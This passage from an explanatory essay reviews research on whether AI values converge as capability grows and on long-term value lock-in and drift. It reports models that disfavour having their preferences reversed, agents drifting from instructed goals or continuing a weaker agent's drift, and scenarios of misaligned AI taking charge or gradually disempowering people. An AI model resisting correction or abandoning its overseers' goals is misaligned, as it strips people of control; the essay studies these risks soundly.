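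His third objection is that shuffling an agent's values is a poor guide to the values it is likely to have. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the numbers, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have grown up with the swapped values. An AI that learned about morality from reasonably good training might be just as unlikely to have them. This is a good objection to treating every ordering of values as equally likely, but it doesn't show that training will work well, which many people who worry about AI doubt.

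Even if Thorstad is wrong, the theorem wouldn't support lumpenspace's conclusion. Its agents have fixed rewards and seek power as a way to get them, and it includes no mechanism for turning a useful means into a final goal.

### What would count against the argument

Lumpenspace names five observations that would count against his view or make it less comforting:

1. Increasingly capable AI models keep exactly the goals they were trained on, through major changes in ontology.
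2. Machines that modify themselves protect whatever goals they started with and don't drift towards expanding their options.
3. Agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.
4. Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in humans or in AI.
5. A singleton fixes a narrow goal in place before selection can act.

He deserves credit for listing these, though the last wouldn't refute his view of the long run, only mean that what he expects would happen too late to matter.

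The opposite results would support him less than he might hope. If models lost their original goals as they learned, or changed them on reflection, Taylor's obliqueness thesis would predict that too, so he would still need to show that the new goals were all moving towards intelligence. A machine spending more and more effort on improving itself wouldn't settle the matter either, because a machine whose final goal was making paperclips would do the same if it were willing to wait.

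The third observation comes closest to a direct test. Researchers could let agents that want intelligence for its own sake compete against agents that want something else, and see which gain more resources. Both kinds would need to be equally able to improve themselves. Otherwise, a win for the first kind would show only that intelligence is useful, which is not in dispute.

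## What AI models show about capability and values, 2024–2026

Without staging a contest between machines with different final goals, researchers can still compare the values that more and less capable machines express. They mostly study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model learns by predicting human writing, and its developers then train it further to be a helpful assistant. Companies often release families of models that differ mainly in size, meaning how many numbers, called *parameters*, are set during training. Larger models are usually more capable.

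In this research, a model's "values" or "preferences" are patterns in what it says or chooses. They needn't involve any feelings.

### What each thesis predicts

| View | Values within a family, as capability rises | Differences between families |
|---|---|---|
| No relation (orthogonality, loosely understood) | No systematic change | No systematic change |
| Diagonality | Move towards a single end point | Shrink towards zero |
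| Obliqueness | Change systematically | Some remain, however capable the models |

A trend among the models companies sell wouldn't refute strong orthogonality, which is about how hard it is to build an AI with given goals, not how likely one is to be built. It would be evidence against the looser view that capability and values are unrelated in practice.

Diagonality and obliqueness are hard to tell apart with today's models. Suppose the values of two model families are 10 units apart in their small models and 5 units apart in their large ones. In still larger models, the gap might keep halving until almost nothing is left, which would fit diagonality, or level off at 4, which would fit obliqueness.

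The models also aren't independent of each other. They learn from overlapping collections of human text, and their developers train them to have certain values. If they agree, it may be because their training was similar.

### Five hundred outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested the preferences of 23 models over 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models saw two outcomes at a time and had to choose one by answering "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't look like a preference.

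They then gave each outcome a utility that varies around an average μ with variance σ². The predicted chance that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The better these utilities predict a model's choices, the more consistent its preferences are.

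More capable models, as measured by a general-knowledge test, had more consistent preferences. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences, like Omohundro's traveller, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

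This fits Taylor's claim that growing intelligence makes values more consistent, but it doesn't show what those values will be. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, which looks like evidence for diagonality, though they suspect the similarity comes from overlapping training text.

The models didn't seem to be moving towards Nick Land's end point. They moderately liked power gained without force, regardless of how capable they were, and the more capable models were more opposed to coercive power. If minds came to want power or intelligence for its own sake as they improved, we might expect more capable models to like power more and oppose coercion less. These results are only slight evidence against Land, because developers train models to disapprove of violence.

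Some of the preferences were probably unintended. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, though the model may deny such a ranking when asked directly. Larger models also tended to be less favourable to futures in which their strong preferences had been reversed, as Omohundro's argument predicts.

### How much the question matters

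A model's answers can depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found significant limitations in surveys meant to measure a model's cultural values. They tested whether the results were stable, whether a model whose answers matched a culture's on a few issues also matched on others, and whether instructions could reliably make a model represent a culture.

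In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the choices from *Utility Engineering* more strictly. If a model would rather have a government free some political prisoners than have a new park, it should also prefer freeing all the prisoners to having the park. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as any less desirable one.

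On average, models passed only about 60% of the comparisons. The results for three sizes of one OpenAI family don't show steady improvement with size:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

Having models reason through a question before answering improved their consistency more than increasing their size did. Models were least consistent about personal freedom, passing about 38% of those comparisons without reasoning and 39% with it. On questions about life and species, they passed 68% without reasoning and 89% with it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the contradictions in human writing on subjects people disagree about. If so, equal liberty may be one of the harder values to pass on to models through human writing.

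The test is strict, because one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure. Most curves still rose overall, so the models weren't choosing at random. The test is also lenient in one respect, because a model that always picked the park would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest but had an unusually flat curve, so part of its success may come from ignoring the differences between versions.

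A model's stated preferences may not guide its actions either. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured how each of seven models ranked a set of outcomes, then gave the models writing and translation tasks with one of those outcomes at stake. The models did no better work for outcomes they ranked highly than for those they ranked low, although other cues did change the quality of their work.

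In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of this problem by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When choosing which questions to answer, the more capable models again made fewer circular choices (correlation −0.67). Six of the 20 strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position, and without them the correlation was −0.60. On workplace tasks, excluding the models with this bias left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

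So more capable models probably have more consistent preferences by simple measures. This weakly favours obliqueness over the view that capability has no effect on values. On the harder test, the trend isn't steady even within one model family.

### Agreement among models

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that they had similar preferences among types of question. The models preferred explaining a concept to recommending a product or making an ethical judgment. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for types of question but only about 0.5 to 0.6 for types of work, where some pairs hardly agreed.

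When allowed to write about anything, the models produced 400 essays, and another model labelled 84% of them "contemplative". When given "free time" with a computer and the internet, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Someone who had seen only the essays would have overestimated how alike the models were.

More capable models were also more averse to tedium. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was boring, such as sorting words, than when it was creative and equally long. Developers have no obvious reason to want this, since many customers buy AI to do boring work. Obliqueness roughly predicts both a preference that grows with capability and differences in what models do when free to act. But human writing is full of complaints about boring work, and more capable models may simply have learned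 that attitude better.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations with human answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. For each model, he measured how much nine factors, such as age and social status, affected its choices. He then measured the distance D between those nine numbers and the human averages. Over a wide range of sizes S,

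D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer to the human average, and halving the distance would take a model 1,024 times as large. The trend also appeared within most model families, so it is less likely to come only from differences between companies. But size explained only half the variation, and the commercial models' sizes were estimates.

Models that approach the same human average end up close to each other. If two models are each within 0.2 of it, they can't be more than 0.4 apart. They are converging on the human average rather than on intelligence as a goal. A closer match isn't necessarily fairer, because the human average includes whatever importance people gave to social status.

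*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents and found less resemblance to people. Most models differed more from their closest country than the two most different countries differed from each other. The more advanced models formed a tight group outside the human range, which the researchers attribute to training that makes models stable and controllable. The two studies can both be right, because a model could approach human judgments about car crashes while its answers about tradition or ambition differ from those of every country.

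Models also increasingly agree on matters that have little to do with morality. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the passages that models and human readers marked in web documents. On the paper's scale, agreement was 0.040 between readers, 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to questions with many good answers, and for one question 95% of the responses were "oak". Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers, but the fifth generation of Claude reversed the trend. It would be surprising if all intelligent minds had a reason to prefer "oak". Shared text and similar training are more likely causes, and they could explain much of the agreement about values too.

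### Same size, different data

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) quite easily gave equally capable models different values, which would have been hard if capability determined values. They used two sizes each of the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and trained each copy on one of two popular collections of questions and answers. They then asked the models 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion, and recorded how often the answers supported, opposed or stayed neutral on each topic.

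The smaller Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. After training on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, it became only 1 point more likely to do so, while its support for immigration rose by 15 points. Most of the change from WildChat came in the first tenth of training. Scores on standard tests of ability didn't fall. A later stage of training, which rewards the answers people prefer, usually changed the models' positions little because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values.

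Of these studies, this one most directly supports the view that values and capability are independent in practice, because the researchers controlled the training. But all four models were small, and opinions on immigration are not final values. A much more capable model might notice that some of its opinions conflict and revise them.

Changes between releases also suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal, and they give little sign that models are converging. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *The Moving Target* (2026) compares successive generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Across 40 comparisons, scores changed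 by 8 percentage points on average, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse.

### Do models come to see the world alike?

A model turns each input into a list of numbers, called its internal *representation*. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even if some models learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the idea is that these representations all approach the true statistical structure of the world.

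Taylor argues that a mind must adapt its values to a new ontology. If capable minds all end up with the same ontology, they would at least be translating their values into the same terms.

Researchers can't compare two models' internal numbers directly, so they often compare which words each model places close together. If seven of the ten words nearest to "liberty" in one model are also among the ten nearest in another, the overlap is 70%. Other measures compare the whole pattern of distances. Both kinds of measure can mislead, because a model processes its input in layers and researchers often report the best match between any two layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs, while two with 80 have 6,400, so larger models have more chances to match by accident.

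Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected similarity scores for how similar models look by chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still agreed more about which inputs were neighbours, but the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction for the best match may have removed the trend, so whether models converge overall remains open.

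Some of the similarity may come from how people build models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained models scored 0.864 on one measure of similarity and trained models only 0.612. Models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters agreed mostly in how they processed the input, not in how they reasoned about it. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models grouped related words together, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms. This suggests the models had learned which words tend to appear together more than what those words mean.

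*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it says there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests, more modestly, that models may come to share a statistical picture of whatever produced their data. Minds that learned from something other than human records might form a different picture.

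These results are weak evidence that ontologies partly converge, and even weaker evidence that values converge. Two models could both place "liberty" near "slavery" and "law" but rank the three differently in value.

### Wrong goals or no goals

A capable machine might fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, as a paperclip maximiser does, or by behaving so inconsistently that no goal explains what it did. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which happens more. They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

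error = bias² + variance.

If a model always gives the same wrong answer, its error is all bias. Variance is the part of the error that comes from answers changing between attempts. Incoherence here is variance divided by total error.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard problems take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the rise, because a model's longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than its shorter ones, though about as accurate.

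The effect of model size depended on the task. In the Qwen 3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, coherence stayed level or fell, though the results were noisy. The researchers also trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

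Incoherence, however, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large model has 0.05 for each, incoherence rises from 25% to 50%.

The tasks also had known right answers, and the researchers believe the training had aimed at roughly the right thing. They say bias could come to dominate as a model improved if developers had trained it towards the wrong objective. The commercial models they tested date from 2025. The study gives reason to doubt that intelligence automatically produces an agent with one steady goal, an assumption behind some arguments about paperclip machines. It offers little evidence on whether different minds would end up wanting the same things.

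### Keeping a goal over time

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own standing instructions, starting from a blank page. Each could test a new version in conversation, adopt it or declare that it had finished. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in all the models' instructions and survived repeated rewriting, in one case through more than 100 rounds. The two Claude models always declared that they had finished, but GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs.

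The study fits obliqueness fairly well, since the models' shared values look like convergence and their different stopping habits look like a lasting difference. But all six models had already been trained as assistants, and companies want assistants to be honest and clear, so that training may explain the shared values. The study also measured values from what the instructions said, not from whether the models followed them.

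Long tasks test whether a model keeps acting on a goal it has been given. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) found that all the agents tested drifted further from their instructions when they had to adapt over a long task under pressure to do something else. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer models drifted much less. Under similar pressure in a simulated stock market, they kept trying to maximise a fund's profits. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its mistake. Both studies gave models their goals through instructions, so the findings are weaker evidence about values a model acquires in training.

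## Whether values can be locked in, and how they drift, 2022–2026

An AI agent that follows its instructions through one long task has kept a goal for only a short time, while people who want equal liberty to last would need institutions that keep it for thousands of years, through changes nobody can foresee. Holden Karnofsky's argument that this may be the most important century in history relied on such institutions being possible. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a 2021 post on his blog, Cold Takes, he admitted that he had been "pretty hand-wavy" about them.

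A year later Lukas Finnveden, the physicist Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a much more detailed case. Their report, published by Forethought as *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They conclude that an institution with such AI and no serious rival could pursue almost any goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They claim only that this would be feasible, not that it is likely or good.

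### Why regimes change

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost World War II. Other regimes have changed because leaders died, soldiers switched sides, or a new invention gave an advantage to people with different values. Finnveden and colleagues look for a way to remove each of these causes.

| Usual cause of change | What might remove it | What could still go wrong |
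|---|---|---|
| Records decay or disappear | Error correction, with copies in many places | Destruction on a worldwide scale |
| Leaders and generations die | AI systems or digital minds that don't age | These minds may change as they learn |
| Officials and soldiers rebel | AI workers that share the institution's goal | People may fail to give AI the right goal |
| Foreign powers interfere | A world government or its equivalent | Alien civilisations |
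| Inventions favour new values | A huge lead over everyone else, or no major inventions left to make | An unexpected weapon or computer attack |

Exact storage is the easiest part. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1% chance of flipping between checks. If the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, it will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time, or about 0.001% with five copies. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also need to spread its copies around the world.

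An institution could store minds as well as texts. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology, but people could ask a digital copy of a founder, or an AI that had spent years learning what the founders meant.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power might use AI to enforce a constitution. It would train an AI to have the goal of enforcing the constitution, then make every military and police robot obey that constitution. It would keep copies of the AI in several places and occasionally reload the original version to check whether the working versions still had the same goal after learning on the job.

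The hardest step is giving the AI the right goal. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would find this easier than today's companies do. It would need AI of only about human ability, and it could ban competing systems, so it could use slow, expensive methods to check its AI. But they are less sure of this step than of the storage. They expect misaligned machines to end up in charge if people fail at this step and build powerful AI anyway.

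Preventing rebellion by watching everyone all the time would also take away much of the equal liberty a society might be trying to protect. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, and the price was likely to fall, so an institution could eventually assign an AI guard to every person. The report suggests that much lighter surveillance, aimed mainly at dangerous weapons and unauthorised space travel, might be enough.

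MacAskill points out that a dictator who could design the population wouldn't need to watch it. He imagines Stalin copying his own mind until every general and police officer was a copy of him. People might also lock in their own values voluntarily. A religious believer could edit their mind so that no evidence would shake their faith, and a community might expect its members to make the values it considered decent just as unshakable.

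### How small the risks must be

If a value has the same chance *p* of being lost in each century, its chance of surviving *n* centuries is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Risk per century | Chance of lasting 100,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 99% |

An institution with a 1% risk of failing each century would be excellent by the standards of past governments, but it would almost certainly not last 100,000 years. Removing 99% of that risk would make it likely to last 100,000 years, but not a million. For an even chance of lasting a trillion years, its risk would have to be about one in 14 billion per century, so it would have to remove recurring dangers almost completely.

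Self-improvement could be one of those dangers. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky as saying that an AI that doesn't prove its changes correct is guaranteed to go wrong over a billion of them, because each carries a separate chance of failure. Even if that chance were one in a million, a billion changes would produce about 1,000 failures on average. Proofs would remove this repeated risk but leave others. Tomasik doubts that anyone could supply them for AI systems as messy as today's.

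The risk need not stay constant, however. MacAskill suggests that a government which was secure for 10 years could use them to make itself secure for the next 20, then for the next 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and half as much again each time. Multiplying the chances of survival gives

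0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81.

It would have an 81% chance of lasting forever, even though it started with only ten fairly secure years. If the risk stayed at 10% in every period, the chance of survival would fall towards zero.

The same arithmetic applies to keeping values open to change. If there is a 1% chance each century that someone permanently locks in their values, the chance that nobody does so in 1,000 centuries is also 0.004%. A society that wanted to keep arguing about its values would have to prevent lock-in almost perfectly, which would itself require some very durable rules.

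### Asking the founders

The meaning of a text can change even when its wording is perfectly preserved, because somebody has to apply it to things its writers never imagined. If Taylor is right, minds that learn more will have to translate the text into new terms. For example, "every person has an equal right to liberty" doesn't specify whether two merged minds are one person or two, so different translators could keep the exact wording and still grant liberty to different beings.

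Finnveden and colleagues would answer this by keeping interpreters from the founding period. For each hard case, the institution would start a fresh copy of a founder, explain the case and ask for a ruling. The copy would not have drifted, because it would not have spent centuries at work. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret the US Constitution.

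Within four years of signing the Constitution, the real Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to create a national bank. Hamilton thought it did and Madison thought it didn't, but in 1816, as president, Madison signed a law creating one. Copies of the two men from 1791 would have given opposite rulings on the bank, and a copy of Madison from 1816 might have ruled differently from the 1791 copy.

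A person whose mind was stored in the past must also learn about the new world before judging it. Suppose Massachusetts had stored Samuel Sewall in 1700 and now asked him whether anyone may own a digital mind. One copy of Sewall might first hear the mind plead for its freedom, while another might first hear how engineers wrote its code. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing many copies in different ways, letting them argue, and taking a majority vote. The vote would cancel out accidental differences between copies. But if 1,000 copies split 510 to 490, Sewall's values didn't really settle the question. And if learning about computers changed every copy in the same way, even a unanimous vote wouldn't reveal the change.

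They propose more safeguards for such cases. Copies that knew less could question those that knew more, and raise the alarm if the better-informed copies reached a conclusion the founders would clearly have rejected. If some argument kept raising alarms, the institution could keep its AI systems away from it. In the extreme, it could stop all progress in philosophy, or in technology too. According to the report, even values that would not survive examination might last this way.

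That would preserve a founder's meaning, but it would also rule out learning anything that threatened that meaning. A colony that banned all further argument about slavery in 1701 would have kept slavery. This also does not refute Taylor's thesis, which is about minds that become more intelligent.

Narrow rules are easier to preserve than broad ones. An AI that enforced a ban on nuclear weapons could get a few odd cases wrong and still stop every obvious use. A ban on selling people might likewise last even if the broader ideal of equal liberty didn't.

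### Drift before the lock

Tomasik thinks there may never be a single goal to preserve. Future AI could be more like an economy than a person, with many parts that pursue their own aims and no overall goal written down. A world government could try to force one goal on every part, and editing software is easier than indoctrinating people. But the same ease of editing means goals could change much faster than human values did, unless somebody worked hard to prevent it. Rivals in a hurry to improve their systems might not make that effort.

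A world of several secure powers might not keep its mixture of values either. MacAskill suggests that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could hold them indefinitely. But Tomasik, replying to a similar argument by Paul Christiano about wealth, says that shares of power would still shift because some investments do better than others and weaker groups often unite against whoever is ahead.

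Tomasik also argues that people who expect the recent growth of compassion to continue may be mistaken. He compares them to an imagined small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and predicts that they always will. He says it would be surprising if, among all the creatures that have ever lived, humans of this century were the ones whose values lasted for billions of years.

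This is a good warning against extending a moral trend of a few centuries into the distant future. It is less convincing as an argument against lock-in, because no earlier creature could copy a mind or design its descendants. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves wildly but still lands in one slot. Even so, Tomasik may be right that values will drift a long way before anyone locks them in, and the values that last could then seem completely alien to people today.

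### When selection stops correcting mistakes

Hanson's theory of *cultural drift* explains how values might go astray without anyone deciding to change them. For most of history, he argues, people lived in many small cultures whose norms kept changing, partly by chance. Famine, disease or a stronger neighbour often destroyed cultures that adopted harmful norms. Today there are fewer and larger cultures, and wealth and peace let them survive bad choices for much longer, so selection corrects fewer mistakes. Norms still change, probably faster than before, as activists and each new generation push for something different.

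Suppose one village in a thousand stops storing grain because its young people find the work dull. A bad harvest empties the village, and the other 999 learn from its example. If the whole world shares one culture and abandons the habit together, no village will still be storing grain to show that the habit was wise.

Hanson's main example is the fall in birth rates. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. At 1.5, each generation is about 71% as large as the last, and after ten generations the population is 3.5% of its original size. If one person in a thousand belonged to a strict religious group that doubled every generation, that group would make up about 97% of the population after the same ten generations. Selection would have returned, and the future of equal liberty would depend on the group's views about it.

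The calculation assumes that hardly any of the group's children leave and that its birth rate never falls. But many children of strict communities leave, and large families became rare in most rich countries within a few generations. Jackson and Medvedev found that national values have moved further apart since 1981, so the world hasn't become a single culture. Ten generations is also about 250 years, and AI may change the world long before then.

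People can also disagree with Hanson about what counts as a mistake. A norm that helps a culture grow may still be cruel, and a woman may have good reasons to want one child rather than six.

The values of machines might also drift. In a 2018 passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson accepts that designers might protect an AI's values by storing them in a small, separate part of the system. But he expects the values of the whole population of such AIs to keep drifting, because of competition and because some would gain influence over others.

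### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another way present values could lose their influence. In this scenario, people keep their values and no machine rebels, but institutions stop responding to those values.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of all spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, then much of their spending power, and then the ability to threaten to withhold their labor or spending.

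Suppose wages supply $80 of every $100 that a state collects in tax. A general strike that halves wages costs the state $40, so it has good reason to listen to the strikers. If taxes on AI companies supply $95 and wages only $5, the same strike costs it $2.50. The constitution could still promise equal liberty, but the government would have much less to lose by breaking that promise. This fits Morris's theory that industrial societies came to favour equality partly because they needed mobile workers and customers.

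People could try to use one institution to defend their place in another, for instance by voting for laws that protect jobs. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they become richer and can spend more. Businesses and countries that refuse to replace people may also fall behind those that replace them.

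Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live comfortably while losing control. If the economy grew a hundredfold and human incomes only doubled, people's share would fall from, say, 60% to 1.2%. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford the basics. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. Aligning each AI with its owner's wishes wouldn't be enough, because the owners would still face pressure to compete.

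Some governments already get most of their revenue from oil rather than from taxes on workers, and many of them give their citizens little say. Norway is an encouraging exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs people to run its hospitals and defend its borders.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out resistance. He says its feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening and react. When customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and cause the failure. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, if people who expect to lose power organise to keep it. Jedlička uses *social singularity* to mean a sudden break in social life caused by people's expectations about AI, perhaps before the AI itself arrives.

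He is right that history rarely follows a smooth trend, but his criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and they answer that economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce each other. Neither paper measures whether resistance would be stronger than these pressures. Timing probably matters most, because a strike works only while employers still need the strikers. Resistance also doesn't guarantee that present values survive, because societies often restrict liberty during serious conflicts and could do so in a conflict over AI.

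### If nobody locks anything in too early

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would discover what is good and want to bring it about, even if they avoided both drift and a premature lock-in and had superintelligent advisers and plenty of time to think.

People today agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want can support the same hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to fill the future with undifferentiated bliss, which the second would consider nearly worthless. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people to walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but they may not be after 100 miles.

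Even if there is an objective moral truth, people with different values might not come to agree. The truth could be so strange that people would learn it and carry on as before, or avoid learning it. If you suspected that after countless years of reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. If there is no such truth, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have even less reason to agree.

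The two philosophers put more hope in compromise. If most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life and a minority wants as many happy beings as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Compromise works less well when both groups want to use all available resources, but in different ways. It could also fail if a few people held all the power, or if one side made threats.

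Equal liberty is hard to protect through this kind of deal. Sewall couldn't have settled his dispute with Saffin by giving him a galaxy, because Sewall objected to slavery everywhere, and the people Saffin enslaved there wouldn't have agreed to the bargain. Saffin could even have demanded more by threatening to enslave more people. A compromise that protected liberty would need a rule that applied in everyone's territory and somebody strong enough to enforce it.

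Locking in the wrong values could forfeit almost all the value that survival makes possible. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives an example with numbers close to his own views. In it, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, achieves only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing every threat to survival would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of that value. Ensuring that humanity reaches the best future if it survives would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%. The comparison leaves out how hard each task is, which he considers the strongest argument against his view.

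He therefore thinks committing now to any particular vision of the future would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for *viatopia*, a state of society from which people could reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would probably have very little risk of catastrophe, many moral views and careful ways of making large decisions. He returned to the idea in an essay for Forethought in January 2026.

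Even viatopia would need some protection against people who wanted to end it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that could be changed only through processes it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. It might also put a few basic rights beyond the reach of any vote. A list of such rights could stop someone like Saffin from bringing back slavery. But the protection would depend on who wrote the list, and the Massachusetts lawmakers of 1701 would probably not have included Adam's freedom.
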